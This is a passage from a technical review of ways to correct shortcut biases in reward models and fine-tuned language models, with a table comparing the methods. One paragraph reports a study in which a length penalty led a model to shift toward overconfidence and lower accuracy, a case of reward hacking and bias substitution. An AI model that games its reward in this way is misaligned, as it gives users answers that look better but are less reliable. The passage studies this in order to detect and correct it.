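Other methods edit a reward model after it has been trained. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns which internal dimensions represent named attributes such as length, and adjusts the layer that produces the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, formatting and word overlap. Some reward models favour long answers and others favour short ones. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model did much better on school mathematics problems when the correct answer was the long one (83.7%) than when it was the short one (49.5%), while four newer models did better when it was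 the short one. A method designed for models that favour length could make those four worse.

Removing one cue can also strengthen another, as in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments with hidden cues. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for each token. Average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. Telling them apart requires training the model against the corrected reward and then checking other attributes. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough information to certify that a correction had succeeded.

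### What each method requires

| Method | What it needs to know about the cue | Extra training or processing |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts with a bias-only model | Roughly where the cue lies | A small model |
| Product of experts with a weak learner | Nothing, if the weak learner finds the cue | A weak model |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Under 5% more time |
| AFLite filtering | Nothing, but it also deletes easy examples | Many linear classifiers |
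| Truncating the update | Group labels on some test data, to choose how much to keep | No retraining |
| GRASP | Whether the strongest direction is unwanted | A second fine-tuning run |
| CAPT | That the events' content is irrelevant | Rewriting every question, including in use |
| Length correction in reward models | The name of the attribute | From none to a small extra model |

Truncation itself needs no labels, as Sun and Troitskii say, but they chose how many components to keep by looking at the gap between groups, and they report the best result. A user without group labels would have to guess how many to keep. The rules that *UNMASK* finds could be used to label the groups when a line of code can detect the cue.

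Methods that act on the update also cannot remove a shortcut learned in pretraining, because they take the original weights as their reference point. GPT-4o's drop in performance on swapped events comes from such a shortcut. CAPT can deal with this kind of shortcut because it changes the model's input, and the older objectives can in principle remove it if the fine-tuning data contains counterexamples.

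Direct comparisons between old and new methods are scarce. Truncation's results on MultiNLI are percentage reductions in a gap between groups, which cannot be compared directly with worst-group accuracies for group DRO or scores on HANS. GRASP was not tested on MultiNLI or HANS, and the largest model in its experiments has 32 billion parameters.
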